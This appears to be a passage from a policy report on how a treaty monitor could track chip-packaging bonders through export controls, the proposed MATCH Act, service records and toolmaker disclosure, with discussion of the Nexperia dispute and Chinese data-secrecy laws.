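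EU law covers visits by engineers separately, under its rules on technical assistance. These rules cover repairs and apply to people based in the EU who work abroad. But they require a licence only when the assistance is linked to certain dangerous uses, mainly weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. As with the Korean and Japanese rules that CSIS examined, ordinary repairs at a commercial memory plant would normally not need a licence.

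The same dangerous uses can make an unlisted machine subject to licensing, and Austria is stricter about this than the Netherlands. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that an Austrian exporter must apply for a licence if it has grounds to suspect such a use. The Netherlands has not adopted this rule, so a Dutch exporter's duty starts only when it knows of the use or the authorities warn it. EV Group might have to apply for a licence for a suspicious order that Besi's Dutch parent could lawfully fill without one. But an undeclared accelerator plant might not count as a military use, and its owner would be unlikely to describe it as one.

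### Getting the records

Under the EU regulation, exporters of dual-use items must keep records of their exports, including the goods, quantity and recipient, for at least five years. Member states must also give their authorities the power to gather information about any order or transaction involving dual-use items. The regulation defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, whether or not they are on the control list.

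Dutch or Austrian officials could therefore argue that they are already entitled to ask for a list of exported bonders. Besi might raise the same objection as Hanmi, that there is nothing to enforce when a machine needs no licence. The officials could reasonably answer that they cannot judge whether an unlisted machine is going to a weapons programme unless they know who is buying it. The argument is weaker for service visits, especially when a foreign subsidiary's staff visit a machine that never needed a licence.

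Member states can exchange export-control information with each other and with the Commission, so the Netherlands and Austria could combine their records. As in Korea and Japan, though, secrecy rules would generally keep officials from passing these records to a treaty monitor. A new EU regulation would be the neatest solution, because it would bind Besi's European companies and EV Group directly and could also authorise disclosure to the monitor. It would normally take much longer to pass than an update to the control list.

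The EU Chips Act of 2023 already has rules for questioning chip companies, but they are meant for dealing with shortages. Normally the Commission maps the industry's weak points with public data and voluntary answers. It can demand answers only after the Council of member states' governments has declared a crisis stage because of a serious chip shortage in the EU. It can then ask about matters such as production capacity and the causes of the disruption. A secret packaging line in another country would not cause a shortage in Europe, so it would not trigger these powers. The maximum fine for failing to answer is also only €300,000, less than five hours of Besi's 2025 revenue.

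The Commission has proposed a revision of the Act that explicitly brings production equipment and advanced packaging into one of its support schemes. According to a Dutch government paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, innovative projects anywhere in the chip supply chain could qualify for a special status, with faster permits and a legal basis for state aid. The revision would not require a toolmaker to report who its customers are. But a government could make record-keeping a condition of its aid, and a toolmaker that wanted help with a new factory might accept.

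### The Nexperia order

In 2025 the Dutch government showed that it could quickly take control of a chip company's decisions. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The order let the minister block or reverse decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe. According to Wingtech, it also barred Nexperia and its subsidiaries from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The government did not take Wingtech's shares, and production could continue. The public learned of the order nearly two weeks later.

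Separately, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in October after claims of mismanagement.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in China, where the company packages much of its output. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars and other manufacturers looked for substitutes. China lifted the block after the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October. In November, about seven weeks after the order, the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill". The EU does not appear to have declared a crisis under the Chips Act, despite the shortage.

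The dispute continued within the company, where the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant and complained that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found signs that he had changed the company's strategy because he expected sanctions, without consulting others internally, and that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the Dutch economy ministry.

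Chinese and Dutch courts have since acted against opposite sides in the dispute. Around the start of September 2026, a Chinese court froze Nexperia assets worth $318 million (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and denies that the ruling has any effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). By mid-November, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)), though the court battle may not explain the whole fall.

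The speed of the first order is encouraging for a monitor. If a government discovered an undeclared packaging plant, it might find an old emergency law that let it act against a toolmaker the same week, before the firm or its customers could move assets or records. The Goods Availability Act may be a poor fit, because it is meant to keep goods available, while a monitor would want a toolmaker to withhold parts or hand over records. Besi could challenge such an order in court.

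Such an order can be expensive, as China's response showed. China controlled a packaging plant that Nexperia's customers needed, and car makers that had no part in the dispute bore much of the cost. China could also put pressure on Besi's plant and customers there. A confidential request for Besi's records would be less provocative than taking control of a Chinese-owned company, so China might retaliate less severely. The Netherlands has objected to the MATCH Act's proposed ban on allied servicing, so it would probably hesitate to use emergency powers to impose one.

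Nexperia's experience also suggests that a monitor should collect records early. The Dutch order legally bound the parent, but the parent could not make its Chinese unit obey. If Besi kept its service logs only at its Chinese offices, a Dutch order might not be enough to get them. Copies already in Duiven would be much easier to obtain.

### Bonders shipped from Asia

A bonder that Besi builds in Malaysia and ships to China generally needs no Dutch or Austrian export license, because it is not exported from the EU. The Dutch foreign ministry told the trade publication Computable that the national measure covers exports from the Netherlands to destinations outside the EU. EU law has no general equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

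The table shows what would change if the Netherlands alone put bonders on its national list. It does not cover the rules on weapons and military uses, and its entries are judgements about how the law would probably apply.

| Transaction | Licence needed now | Licence needed after a Dutch listing |
|---|---|---|
| Besi ships a bonder from the Netherlands to China | No | Yes |
| Besi or EV Group ships a bonder from Austria to China | No | Only if Austria invokes the Dutch list |
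| Besi's Malaysian plant ships a bonder to China | No | No |
| Besi sends a specially designed heater from the Netherlands to Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Besi sends controlled design files from the Netherlands to Malaysia | No | Yes |
| A Dutch engineer repairs a bonder in China | No | Not for the visit, but possibly for parts and files |
| A local engineer repairs it with parts from Malaysia | No | No |

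Rules on brokering narrow the gap slightly. Under these rules, a broker is someone in the EU who arranges a sale between two countries outside it, which could include Besi's Dutch staff if they negotiated the sale of a Malaysian-built bonder to a Chinese plant. Both countries have extended their brokering controls to unlisted goods, Austria in section 15 of its Foreign Trade Act and the Netherlands in its Strategic Services Act. The Austrian rule applies once the authorities have warned the broker. But both countries' controls on brokering unlisted goods apply only to the same weapons and military uses as the rules on unlisted exports. They also wouldn't apply if Besi's Malaysian subsidiary negotiated the sale itself.

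The strongest remaining control is over what the Asian plants receive from Europe. If Besi needed a Dutch or Austrian licence to send designs, software or critical parts for a new bonder to Malaysia, the government could require Besi, as a condition of the licence, to report the serial number and destination of every machine built with them. This would work best for hybrid bonders, because their designs are still changing and the plants will need new files. It would do little about older TC bonders whose drawings are already in Asia and whose parts local suppliers can make.

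Malaysia, another of Besi's home jurisdictions, could close more of the gap by using its own export-control law to license the bonders that leave Besi's plant there. No export law would cover machines that Besi built in China for Chinese customers, because the machines would never cross a border. For those, a monitor would have to rely on China's cooperation or on sales records that Besi had already sent to Duiven.

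## The MATCH Act and the conflict between banning service and learning from it

Besi can generally ship a bonder from Malaysia to China without a Dutch licence, but a proposed American law, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could require an American licence to repair it. The bill would press allied governments to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their companies. The sponsors were mainly concerned with wafer tools, but the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover bonders at some Chinese plants. A monitor would also have to consider what information it would lose if engineers stopped visiting.

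### From the April bill to the defence package

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and Senate in April 2026. The original House text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If any of them failed to, American officials would have to require licences for all servicing at the covered plants and refuse to grant them. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version has the same deadline and policy of denial.

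The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, soon offered a milder text. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, gives allies 240 days and requires a licence for servicing but doesn't tell officials to refuse one. A later paragraph makes this less clear, because it has officials certify that export applications face a presumption of denial and that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean that servicing also faces a presumption of denial, or only that the United States and its allies treat applications alike. In June he filed much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

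| Version | Time for allies to align | Possible extension | Servicing at listed plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original House bill, April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| House substitute, April 2026 | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required; standard of review unclear |
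| House defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | 240 days | 60 days | Same as the substitute |
| Compromise reported in December 2026 | 150 days or about eight months; reports differ | Not reported | American permission required, but no outright ban |

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 4 December Bloomberg's Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the MATCH Act in the combined package. The negotiators had softened the rules on servicing but otherwise changed little. The text was still unpublished, and Congress had not yet voted on it. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act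 had a good chance of becoming law.

The deadline in the compromise is uncertain. Hindustan Times gives eight months, which matches the House substitute, while Yeni Şafak's *Jetten'den ABD'nin çip yasa tasarısına tepki* still gives 150 days. If the president signed the package at the end of December, allies would have until late May or late August 2027, and the House extension could move the later date to late October. Chinese buyers had only four months' notice of Japan's 2023 controls but stocked up heavily before they took effect. The House texts allow an extension only if officials have taken steps to prevent the stockpiling of "key chokepoint" equipment and its components. That condition would not cover spare heaters for bonders unless officials classified bonders as key chokepoint equipment.

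### Whether the definitions reach bonders

None of the House texts mentions packaging or bonders. The texts would control chokepoint equipment throughout China and a much wider class of "applicable items" at certain plants. The original text names tools that make the vertical connections through memory dies, so its drafters were probably thinking about HBM, but it does not name the machines that stack the dies.

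A foreign machine is an applicable item if it has any controlled American content, or if it contains a chip that was presumably designed or made, even indirectly, with technology under American export control. A bonder's control board contains many chips, and very few chips are made without American software or equipment. Even if Hanmi replaced every American part in its machines, they could therefore still fall under the definition.

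This reasoning extends the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods. Because repairs are services, the bill adds a second step. Once the United States claims authority over the bonder, it can require a licence from anyone who services it. Baumgartner suggests doing this partly through General Prohibition 10, which already bars people from servicing an item they know was involved in an export violation. That rule suits smuggled machines better than bonders that Hanmi sold lawfully. The Commerce Department would probably need a new regulation for the lawfully sold ones. The bill would also let officials restrict the American components that foreign toolmakers buy, which might persuade the toolmakers to comply even if their governments objected.

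The resulting power would be much wider than the Korean, Japanese and European controls on services, which mostly require a link to weapons. It would cover installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote help, and it would apply to a local engineer who never crossed a border. Read literally, it would require a Chinese memory maker's own technicians to get an American licence, though the United States could hardly enforce that.

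A separate ban on exports to the listed plants covers parts. It applies to allied countries that make chokepoint equipment and have not matched the American controls. South Korea might not be in that group if officials decided that neither bonders nor any other Korean tool counted as chokepoint equipment. Hanmi could then need an American licence to install a heater at a Chinese plant but not to ship one there.

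Whether a plant is on the list depends mainly on its owner and its products. The House substitute and the June amendment cover plants that make "advanced-node" chips, a term they borrow from the export regulations. They also cover plants belonging to three companies, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if American controls on users or uses already restricted them on 1 January 2026. CXMT was not on the Entity List a few weeks before that date, but controls on uses can apply to an unlisted company's plant because of what it makes, so CXMT's most advanced DRAM plants would probably count. A separate CXMT packaging site is a harder case, but the wording seems to require that the company was restricted, not the particular building, which would bring in the site too.

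Independent packaging contractors are the largest gap in the bill's coverage. The original bill covered any plant "manufacturing at the direction of" a listed company, but the substitute dropped this phrase. A contractor that stacks memory for CXMT would now be covered only if officials decided that stacking finished dies is part of producing advanced-node chips.

Officials could close the gap by designating bonders as chokepoint equipment in the yearly review the bill requires. Equipment qualifies if no country of concern, including China, makes comparable machines in high volume. TC bonders for HBM would probably qualify today, since press reports in 2025 named only one Chinese firm as a possible replacement for Hanmi.

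The table applies these definitions to a Korean TC bonder in China, assuming the servicing rules have taken effect. The entries are judgements about how officials would probably read the texts.

| Site of the bonder | Original House bill | House substitute | House substitute, with bonders designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's advanced DRAM plant | Licence needed | Probably | Licence needed |
| Separate CXMT packaging site | Licence needed | Probably | Licence needed |
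| Chinese contractor stacking memory for CXMT | Licence needed | Unclear | Licence needed |
| Existing foreign-owned packaging plant | Only if it works for a listed firm | No | No |
| Undeclared plant run by another Chinese firm | Only if it makes advanced-node chips or has ties to a listed firm | Only if it makes advanced-node chips | Licence needed |

The December compromise could change these answers. Eastland reports that companies will need permission to service "restricted tools". If the final wording limits the requirement to chokepoint equipment, bonders will be exempt until officials designate them. If it keeps the phrase "any applicable item", the column for the substitute should still be roughly correct.

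### The dispute over allied servicing

Supporters of the bill point out that ASML and Tokyo Electron, unlike American toolmakers, are still allowed to service advanced Chinese plants, including machines they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk calls this a major gap. Service keeps the machines producing and can improve them. It also teaches the plant's own technicians, which is presumably why the bill's definition includes training and maintenance advice. YMTC survived after 2022, probably with some Dutch and Japanese help, which is consistent with the supporters' argument.

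Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers want the controls to cover whole companies because a Chinese firm could buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. A monitor would have the same worry about bonders. A company-wide rule would not help anyone find a bonder after it moved, but an engineer who returned to the old plant would notice that it was gone.

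ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. The argument is still plausible, but Chinese suppliers' share of the country's tool purchases had already more than doubled since 2021, while allied firms were free to provide service. A ban would speed up this shift, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The bill would also restrict foreign supplies to Chinese toolmakers, which should slow them down somewhat. The risk that China will replace foreign tools with its own is a more serious objection for bonders than for lithography machines, because bonders are easier to copy.

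European governments object mainly to the United States making the decision for them. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten considers the bill unnecessary given existing controls, according to ANP's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*. After EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, rejected changes meant to protect European industry.

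The concession on servicing did not satisfy the Dutch government. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* relays a Bloomberg report that it still wanted to stop the bill and, if the bill passed, would consider how to resist its application. This matters for a monitor because the Netherlands can demand records from Besi, and a Dutch government resisting an American rule on service visits would be less likely to hand over reports of those visits, even if it supported the AI treaty.

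### What each policy would deny and reveal

Under open service, engineers visit whenever the plant asks, and the plant gets all the help it can pay for. The engineers may learn a lot about its bonders, but their employer has no duty to tell anyone. A ban ends both the help and the visits, so the last service record soon becomes a poor guide to where the machines are and how much they produce. The toolmaker's local engineers might also move to a Chinese rival and file their reports there instead. The specialist cited by Hindustan Times names Shanghai Aishengna as the likely rival in ASML's case.

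Licensing is a compromise between these policies. The toolmaker would presumably have to name the plant, the machine and the planned work before each visit, so the government would build a dated list of bonders in use. But a licence proves only that a visit was allowed, and none of the House texts requires the engineer to report afterwards. The lists of equipment and plants go to congressional committees, not an international body, and the June amendment lets officials keep their reports confidential. A useful scheme would therefore need a licence condition requiring the engineer to record the machine's serial number, location, bond count and replaced parts, and a legal way to share that record with the monitor.

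Licensing can also limit production, because a broken bonder stands idle while its owner waits for permission. In the earlier model of 100 bonders, each running machine has 0.6 failures a year. Suppose the plant has no spares and cannot make any repair itself. If each repair takes *w* years, including the wait for a licence, the long-run share of machines running is

1 / (1 + 0.6*w*).

About 91 of the 100 bonders would be running at any time with a 60-day wait, and about 77 with a 180-day wait. Under a complete ban, between 41 and 74 would still be running after two years, and the number would keep falling. Slow licensing would reduce the plant's output without shutting it down, and a government could approve repairs faster or slower as the plant's behaviour changed.

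| Policy | Effect on production | What a monitor could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open service | Almost none | A good deal, but only if toolmakers share their records | The toolmaker helps the plant without having to report anything |
| Licensed and reported service | A small loss, which grows if approvals slow down | Which machines are in use, where they stand and which parts they need | The owner can avoid reports by using its own technicians |
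| Banned service | Good output might halve in one to four years if every maker took part | Very little after the last visit | The monitor cannot tell how well the ban is working |

Licensed and reported service is better while a state appears to be complying, and a ban is worth considering only if the state breaks the treaty. Even then, the toolmakers should first inspect the machines one last time where they can, so that the monitor knows how many bonders were working when the ban began. Announcing the ban months in advance, as the MATCH Act in effect does, would give the owner time to stockpile parts or move machines before that inspection.

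An undeclared plant would receive no official service under any of these policies and would probably get its foreign parts through a declared plant. A monitor could restrict this supply without stopping service visits if toolmakers supplied a new heater only when the declared plant returned the failed one and an engineer confirmed that the failed heater's serial number belonged to a machine there. A ban would end both the legal supply and the engineer's visits, so the monitor would have to look for smuggled or copied parts.

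The exchange would also give the monitor a count to check. If a line of 15 bonders needs three heaters in an average year, it would need six or more by chance in about one year out of twelve, but ten or more only about once in 900 years. So a plant could divert two or three heaters without attracting much attention if nobody checked the failed ones. But an undeclared line of the same size would need that many every year, and the repeated excess would be much harder to explain.

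## Customer secrecy and the commercial reasons not to report

A rule that made toolmakers report their service visits would strain their relations with customers. A memory maker that learned its bonder supplier was passing service records to a government might buy its next machines elsewhere. The United States has twice asked chip companies for information about their customers. In 2021 the largest Asian chipmakers withheld their customers' names from the Commerce Department, but in 2025 a congressional committee obtained details of the main Chinese customers of five big toolmakers.

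### The 2021 questionnaire

By 2021 a chip shortage had idled American car factories, and the Commerce Department wanted to know whether some buyers were hoarding chips. For months it had asked companies how they allocated their supply, but many refused to hand over business data, according to Fortune (2021). In September the department gave them 45 days to fill in a questionnaire.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) invited answers from chip designers, manufacturers, packagers, buyers and equipment suppliers, in the United States and abroad, so a bonder maker could have answered. Each producer was to list its products with the largest backlogs and, for each product, give the past month's sales, the places where it made and packaged the chips, and the three largest customers with their shares of sales. Other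 questions covered stocks, unused capacity, expansion plans and changes in equipment purchases. A company could mark answers as confidential if it also filed a public version.

Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned she might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The United States could also compel foreign chipmakers with American operations to answer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*.

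The companies objected to giving the American government the data at all, even with a promise of confidentiality. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Taiwan's economy ministry said local chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. One investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming its customers to foreign governments. South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request.

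Raimondo called the heads of the major chipmakers in the two weeks before the November deadline, and all promised to comply. But TSMC included nothing specific to any customer, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. Samsung also left out customer information, citing its contracts, after consulting the department. The South Korean government said it had coordinated the level and content of the answers with the United States (eeNews Analog). Samsung and SK hynix grouped their sales by chip use instead of by client, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021). ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* suggests that the Korean firms did submit some customer names, marked as private, but Samsung's own statement is better evidence that it did not.

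The U.S. Department of Commerce still learned from more than 150 responses that the median buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. It could measure the shortage without knowing who bought from whom, but a monitor looking for an undeclared packaging line would need the names that the companies left out.

Raimondo does not appear to have carried out her threat in 2021, so the episode shows only what companies disclose when threatened with compulsion. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since surveyed the microelectronics industry. Federal law requires the companies it contacts to answer, and the bureau may publish the results only as totals.

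### Five toolmakers and their Chinese customers

In November 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron. These five firms make most of the world's wafer-processing tools. According to DIGITIMES, the committee asked for their Chinese revenue since 2022, their applications for export licences, the tool models they had shipped each year, and details of their 30 largest customers in China.

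Lam missed the first deadline and then an extended one. In February 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP publicly criticised the company in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). They gave Lam until 21 February and warned of possible enforcement measures, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Call Out Lam Research for Noncompliance in China Sales Probe* (2025). All five firms had cooperated by that October, when the committee published its findings in *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

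China spent $38 billion with the five firms in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of that spending. The committee also found that eight companies were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. It named five of them, including YMTC and SMIC's Beijing branch, because they were "restricted", meaning they or their parent companies were on an American export, investment or military list.

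The committee withheld much of the detail. It published ASML's 2024 sales to companies already restricted at the time ($2.98 billion) and Tokyo Electron's ($1.23 billion), but not what each customer bought. It also did not name some firms, including a toolmaker that applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024. American officials approved 110 of those applications and refused 22.

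Lam's sales data for individual customers showed a shift that a national total would have hidden. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million. But its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, so newer customers more than made up for the loss. The committee suspected that the newer customers were doing the same work as the companies they replaced, but it did not accuse Lam of breaking the law. A monitor could similarly use bonder sales to notice when orders move from a known packaging plant to an unfamiliar company.

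The figures had weaknesses that a monitor would also face. The firms' financial years differed, and Applied Materials counted restricted customers in its own way, so the committee left the company out of several comparisons. The committee also assumed the firms' data were accurate. A list of buyers does not show where the machines are, so the committee recommended location tracking, along with export notices and routine checks by toolmakers inside their customers' plants.

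It is hard to be sure why the committee got so much more than the Commerce Department had. The committee dealt with only five firms and could single out the one that delayed. The firms also knew that it would not put their answers in a public docket, and they could comment on its findings before publication. The customers' identities probably mattered too, since TSMC was protecting Apple, which provided a quarter of its sales, whereas the toolmakers were disclosing information about Chinese companies that had little support in Congress. A treaty monitor would want records on Samsung and Micron as well as on Chinese plants, so it should expect resistance closer to what the Commerce Department met in 2021.

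### What a bonder maker knows and promises to keep secret

A bonder maker can learn more about a plant than an ordinary supplier can, because it installs the machines and helps run them. Someone who knew how many TC bonders a memory maker had bought could estimate how many dies it would stack in a year, and rivals would pay well for that kind of information.

| What the maker knows | What a competitor could infer |
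|---|---|
| Number of bonders ordered and their delivery dates | Future capacity, and when it will start production |
| Scrap, alarms and time per bond | Yield and cost |
| Model, bond head and nozzle size | Dimensions of a product before its launch |
| Date on which engineers begin to qualify a new process | Roughly when the product will ship |
| Other makers' bonders on the same floor | How far the customer depends on each supplier |

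The machines a customer orders can reveal what it plans to make. One of Hanmi's 2.5D bonders handles chips of 40 by 40 millimetres, and another handles much larger interposers, so a foundry's order is a clue to the size of its planned packages. Hanmi also planned to launch a bonder for wider HBM dies in the second half of 2026. A memory maker that ordered it early would reveal part of its next design.

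Contracts between toolmakers and chipmakers usually contain a confidentiality clause or refer to a separate non-disclosure agreement. A typical clause covers anything the supplier learns at the plant, lets the supplier use it only for that job, and restricts access to employees who need it. The duty commonly lasts for several years after the contract ends. Most clauses allow disclosure that the law requires, but the supplier must warn the customer first and disclose no more than required. This exception does not cover a ministry's request for voluntary disclosure, which helps to explain why Samsung cited its contracts in 2021.

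Stock-exchange rules force toolmakers to disclose some orders. A company on South Korea's main exchange must announce any single supply contract worth at least 5% of its previous year's sales, which for Hanmi in 2026 is about 28.8 billion won. At roughly 3 billion won per machine, a customer could order nine bonders at a time without Hanmi having to announce it. Hanmi's order from a Taiwanese foundry was apparently just below the threshold, and 이 reports that both the buyer and the value are confidential. Yet in January Hanmi announced an order from SK hynix worth only a third of the threshold, so the Taiwanese buyer may have insisted on secrecy.

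### Hanmi's business in China

Hanmi's dealings with China show how little outsiders can learn about a sensitive customer, and why the supplier might want to keep such dealings secret. The halt to TC bonder shipments reported in May 2025 was never confirmed. According to the original Chinese report, relayed in TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025), the possible local replacement, PrecisioNext, had not yet proved its machines in mass production, and the halt would sharply slow the growth of China's HBM capacity and raise wafer costs by nearly 30%.

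Yet ten months later, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Hanmi was about to supply 2.5D bonders to a Chinese foundry. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, since the first concerned only the machines that stack HBM. But Hanmi also took its bonder for wider HBM dies to a trade fair in Shanghai that month, which is weak evidence that it still hoped to sell to Chinese memory makers. A monitor with access to Hanmi's delivery records could quickly tell whether the halt never happened, was temporary, or covered only some products.

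Hanmi had good reason not to upset a new Chinese customer. Its sales fell sharply in the first quarter of 2026, but its chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, expected them to grow by more than 40% over the whole year. That would add about 230 billion won, the price of roughly 77 TC bonders. It is unclear how much of that growth Hanmi expected from China. If a Chinese foundry thought that Hanmi would report its purchases and ASMPT would not, it could also buy from ASMPT, which already sells to Chinese packaging contractors.

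If Hanmi refused to sell, it would lose the whole sale. If it reported what it sells, it would lose only some of the customer's trust, though that could also lose it business. A government would therefore probably find it easier to persuade Hanmi to report sales than to halt them.

### Chinese laws against disclosure

A toolmaker that reported on Chinese plants might also break Chinese law. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies" without official approval. The fine for a serious breach can reach 5 million yuan, about a third of the price of one TC bonder. The authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence, which would worry a toolmaker far more.

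The wording leaves some room for a treaty. A service log at a Chinese office is data stored in China, but a sales list that Hanmi keeps in Korea is not. An international monitor may not be a judicial or law-enforcement body, though a trade ministry collecting the same log to enforce its export controls probably would be. A toolmaker could avoid much of the problem by routinely sending each log to its headquarters, long before any government asked for it. It would still need a security assessment from the Chinese authorities if they had classed the log as "important data".

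China's law on state secrets is more dangerous for individual engineers. It covers economic development, science and technology, so the authorities could classify the output of a plant that made accelerators for the government. In 2023 China also widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data that concern national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. A local engineer who told a foreign body about an undeclared bonder could go to prison. That risk limits what whistleblower protection in other countries can achieve.

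Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to "implement or assist in implementing" another country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations, and it lets victims sue for damages in a Chinese court. A toolmaker that withheld heaters from one Chinese plant on American orders would be an obvious target for such a suit. A reporting duty looks safer because a list of machines is not a restriction, and safer still if it covers bonders everywhere, because it then does not single out China.

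The Chinese government can also punish a foreign company without going to court, by adding the company to its unreliable entity list. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, which takes apart Chinese chips, and barred people and organisations in China from supplying it with information. TechInsights can still buy a phone and take it apart, but a bonder maker depends on access to its customers' plants, so it would lose both sales and observations under a similar ban.

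These obstacles would matter much less if China joined the treaty. The Data Security Law allows disclosure with official approval, and the treaty could oblige China to approve routine reports in advance. If China stayed out, or joined and then cheated, a monitor would have to rely on records that the toolmakers already kept outside China.

### Legal compulsion and equal duties

A binding order is the simplest way around a confidentiality clause, because most clauses allow disclosure that the law requires. It also lets the toolmaker tell an angry customer that it had no choice. The US Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order under it. A Korean or Dutch reporting law could copy that protection, although a Chinese court could ignore it and award damages to be collected from the toolmaker's assets in China.

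If a ministry asked Hanmi about one suspicious plant, Hanmi would customarily have a duty to warn the plant's owner, who would then have time to move the bonders. An annual report on every machine avoids this problem, because a warning that every customer receives each year doesn't reveal which plant the ministry suspects. For urgent inquiries about a single plant, the law would have to forbid the toolmaker from warning anyone.

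A legal duty to report does not stop customers from changing suppliers, so it has to apply to all the makers at once. Hanmi would have much less to fear from such a law if Hanwha, ASMPT and Shinkawa had to file the same report. The toolmaker inquiry shows what can happen when rules differ, since sales by the three American firms to restricted Chinese companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sold those companies much more. Those rules limited sales, though, and customers would presumably react less strongly to a rule that only made them give up some secrecy.

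Equal reporting duties would still not cover toolmakers in a country that refused to take part. An honest Chinese plant might accept being reported to the monitor in order to get a proven bonder, but a dishonest one would have a strong reason to buy from PrecisioNext, even if the machine was worse, because PrecisioNext would have no duty to report the sale if China stayed out. As Chinese bonders improve, the monitor's list would increasingly miss the plants that the monitor most wanted to find.

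### Totals, secure handling and payment

Companies object much less to giving totals, as the Korean chipmakers showed when they grouped their sales by use. But a count of the bonders in a country cannot show that one of them is in the wrong place. Totals also may not keep companies' figures secret when an industry has few members. South Korea has two large HBM producers, so either could subtract its own bonders from a published national total to find out how many the other had. Totals are useful for public reports, as long as the monitor has the underlying list.

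The monitor could instead collect less information by sending each toolmaker the serial numbers of that maker's bonders at declared sites and asking only about machines missing from the list. The toolmaker would not have to reveal anything about yields or recipes, and the monitor would see full service records only for machines it had reason to investigate. However, the monitor could miss a bonder that its owner had declared at one site and secretly moved to another, unless the toolmaker also reported any visit or delivery that didn't match the declared address.

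The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its secrecy rules in a Confidentiality Annex. A member state can mark information it submits as confidential. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) see such information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW's head must investigate suspected leaks and can lift the immunity of a staff member who is responsible.

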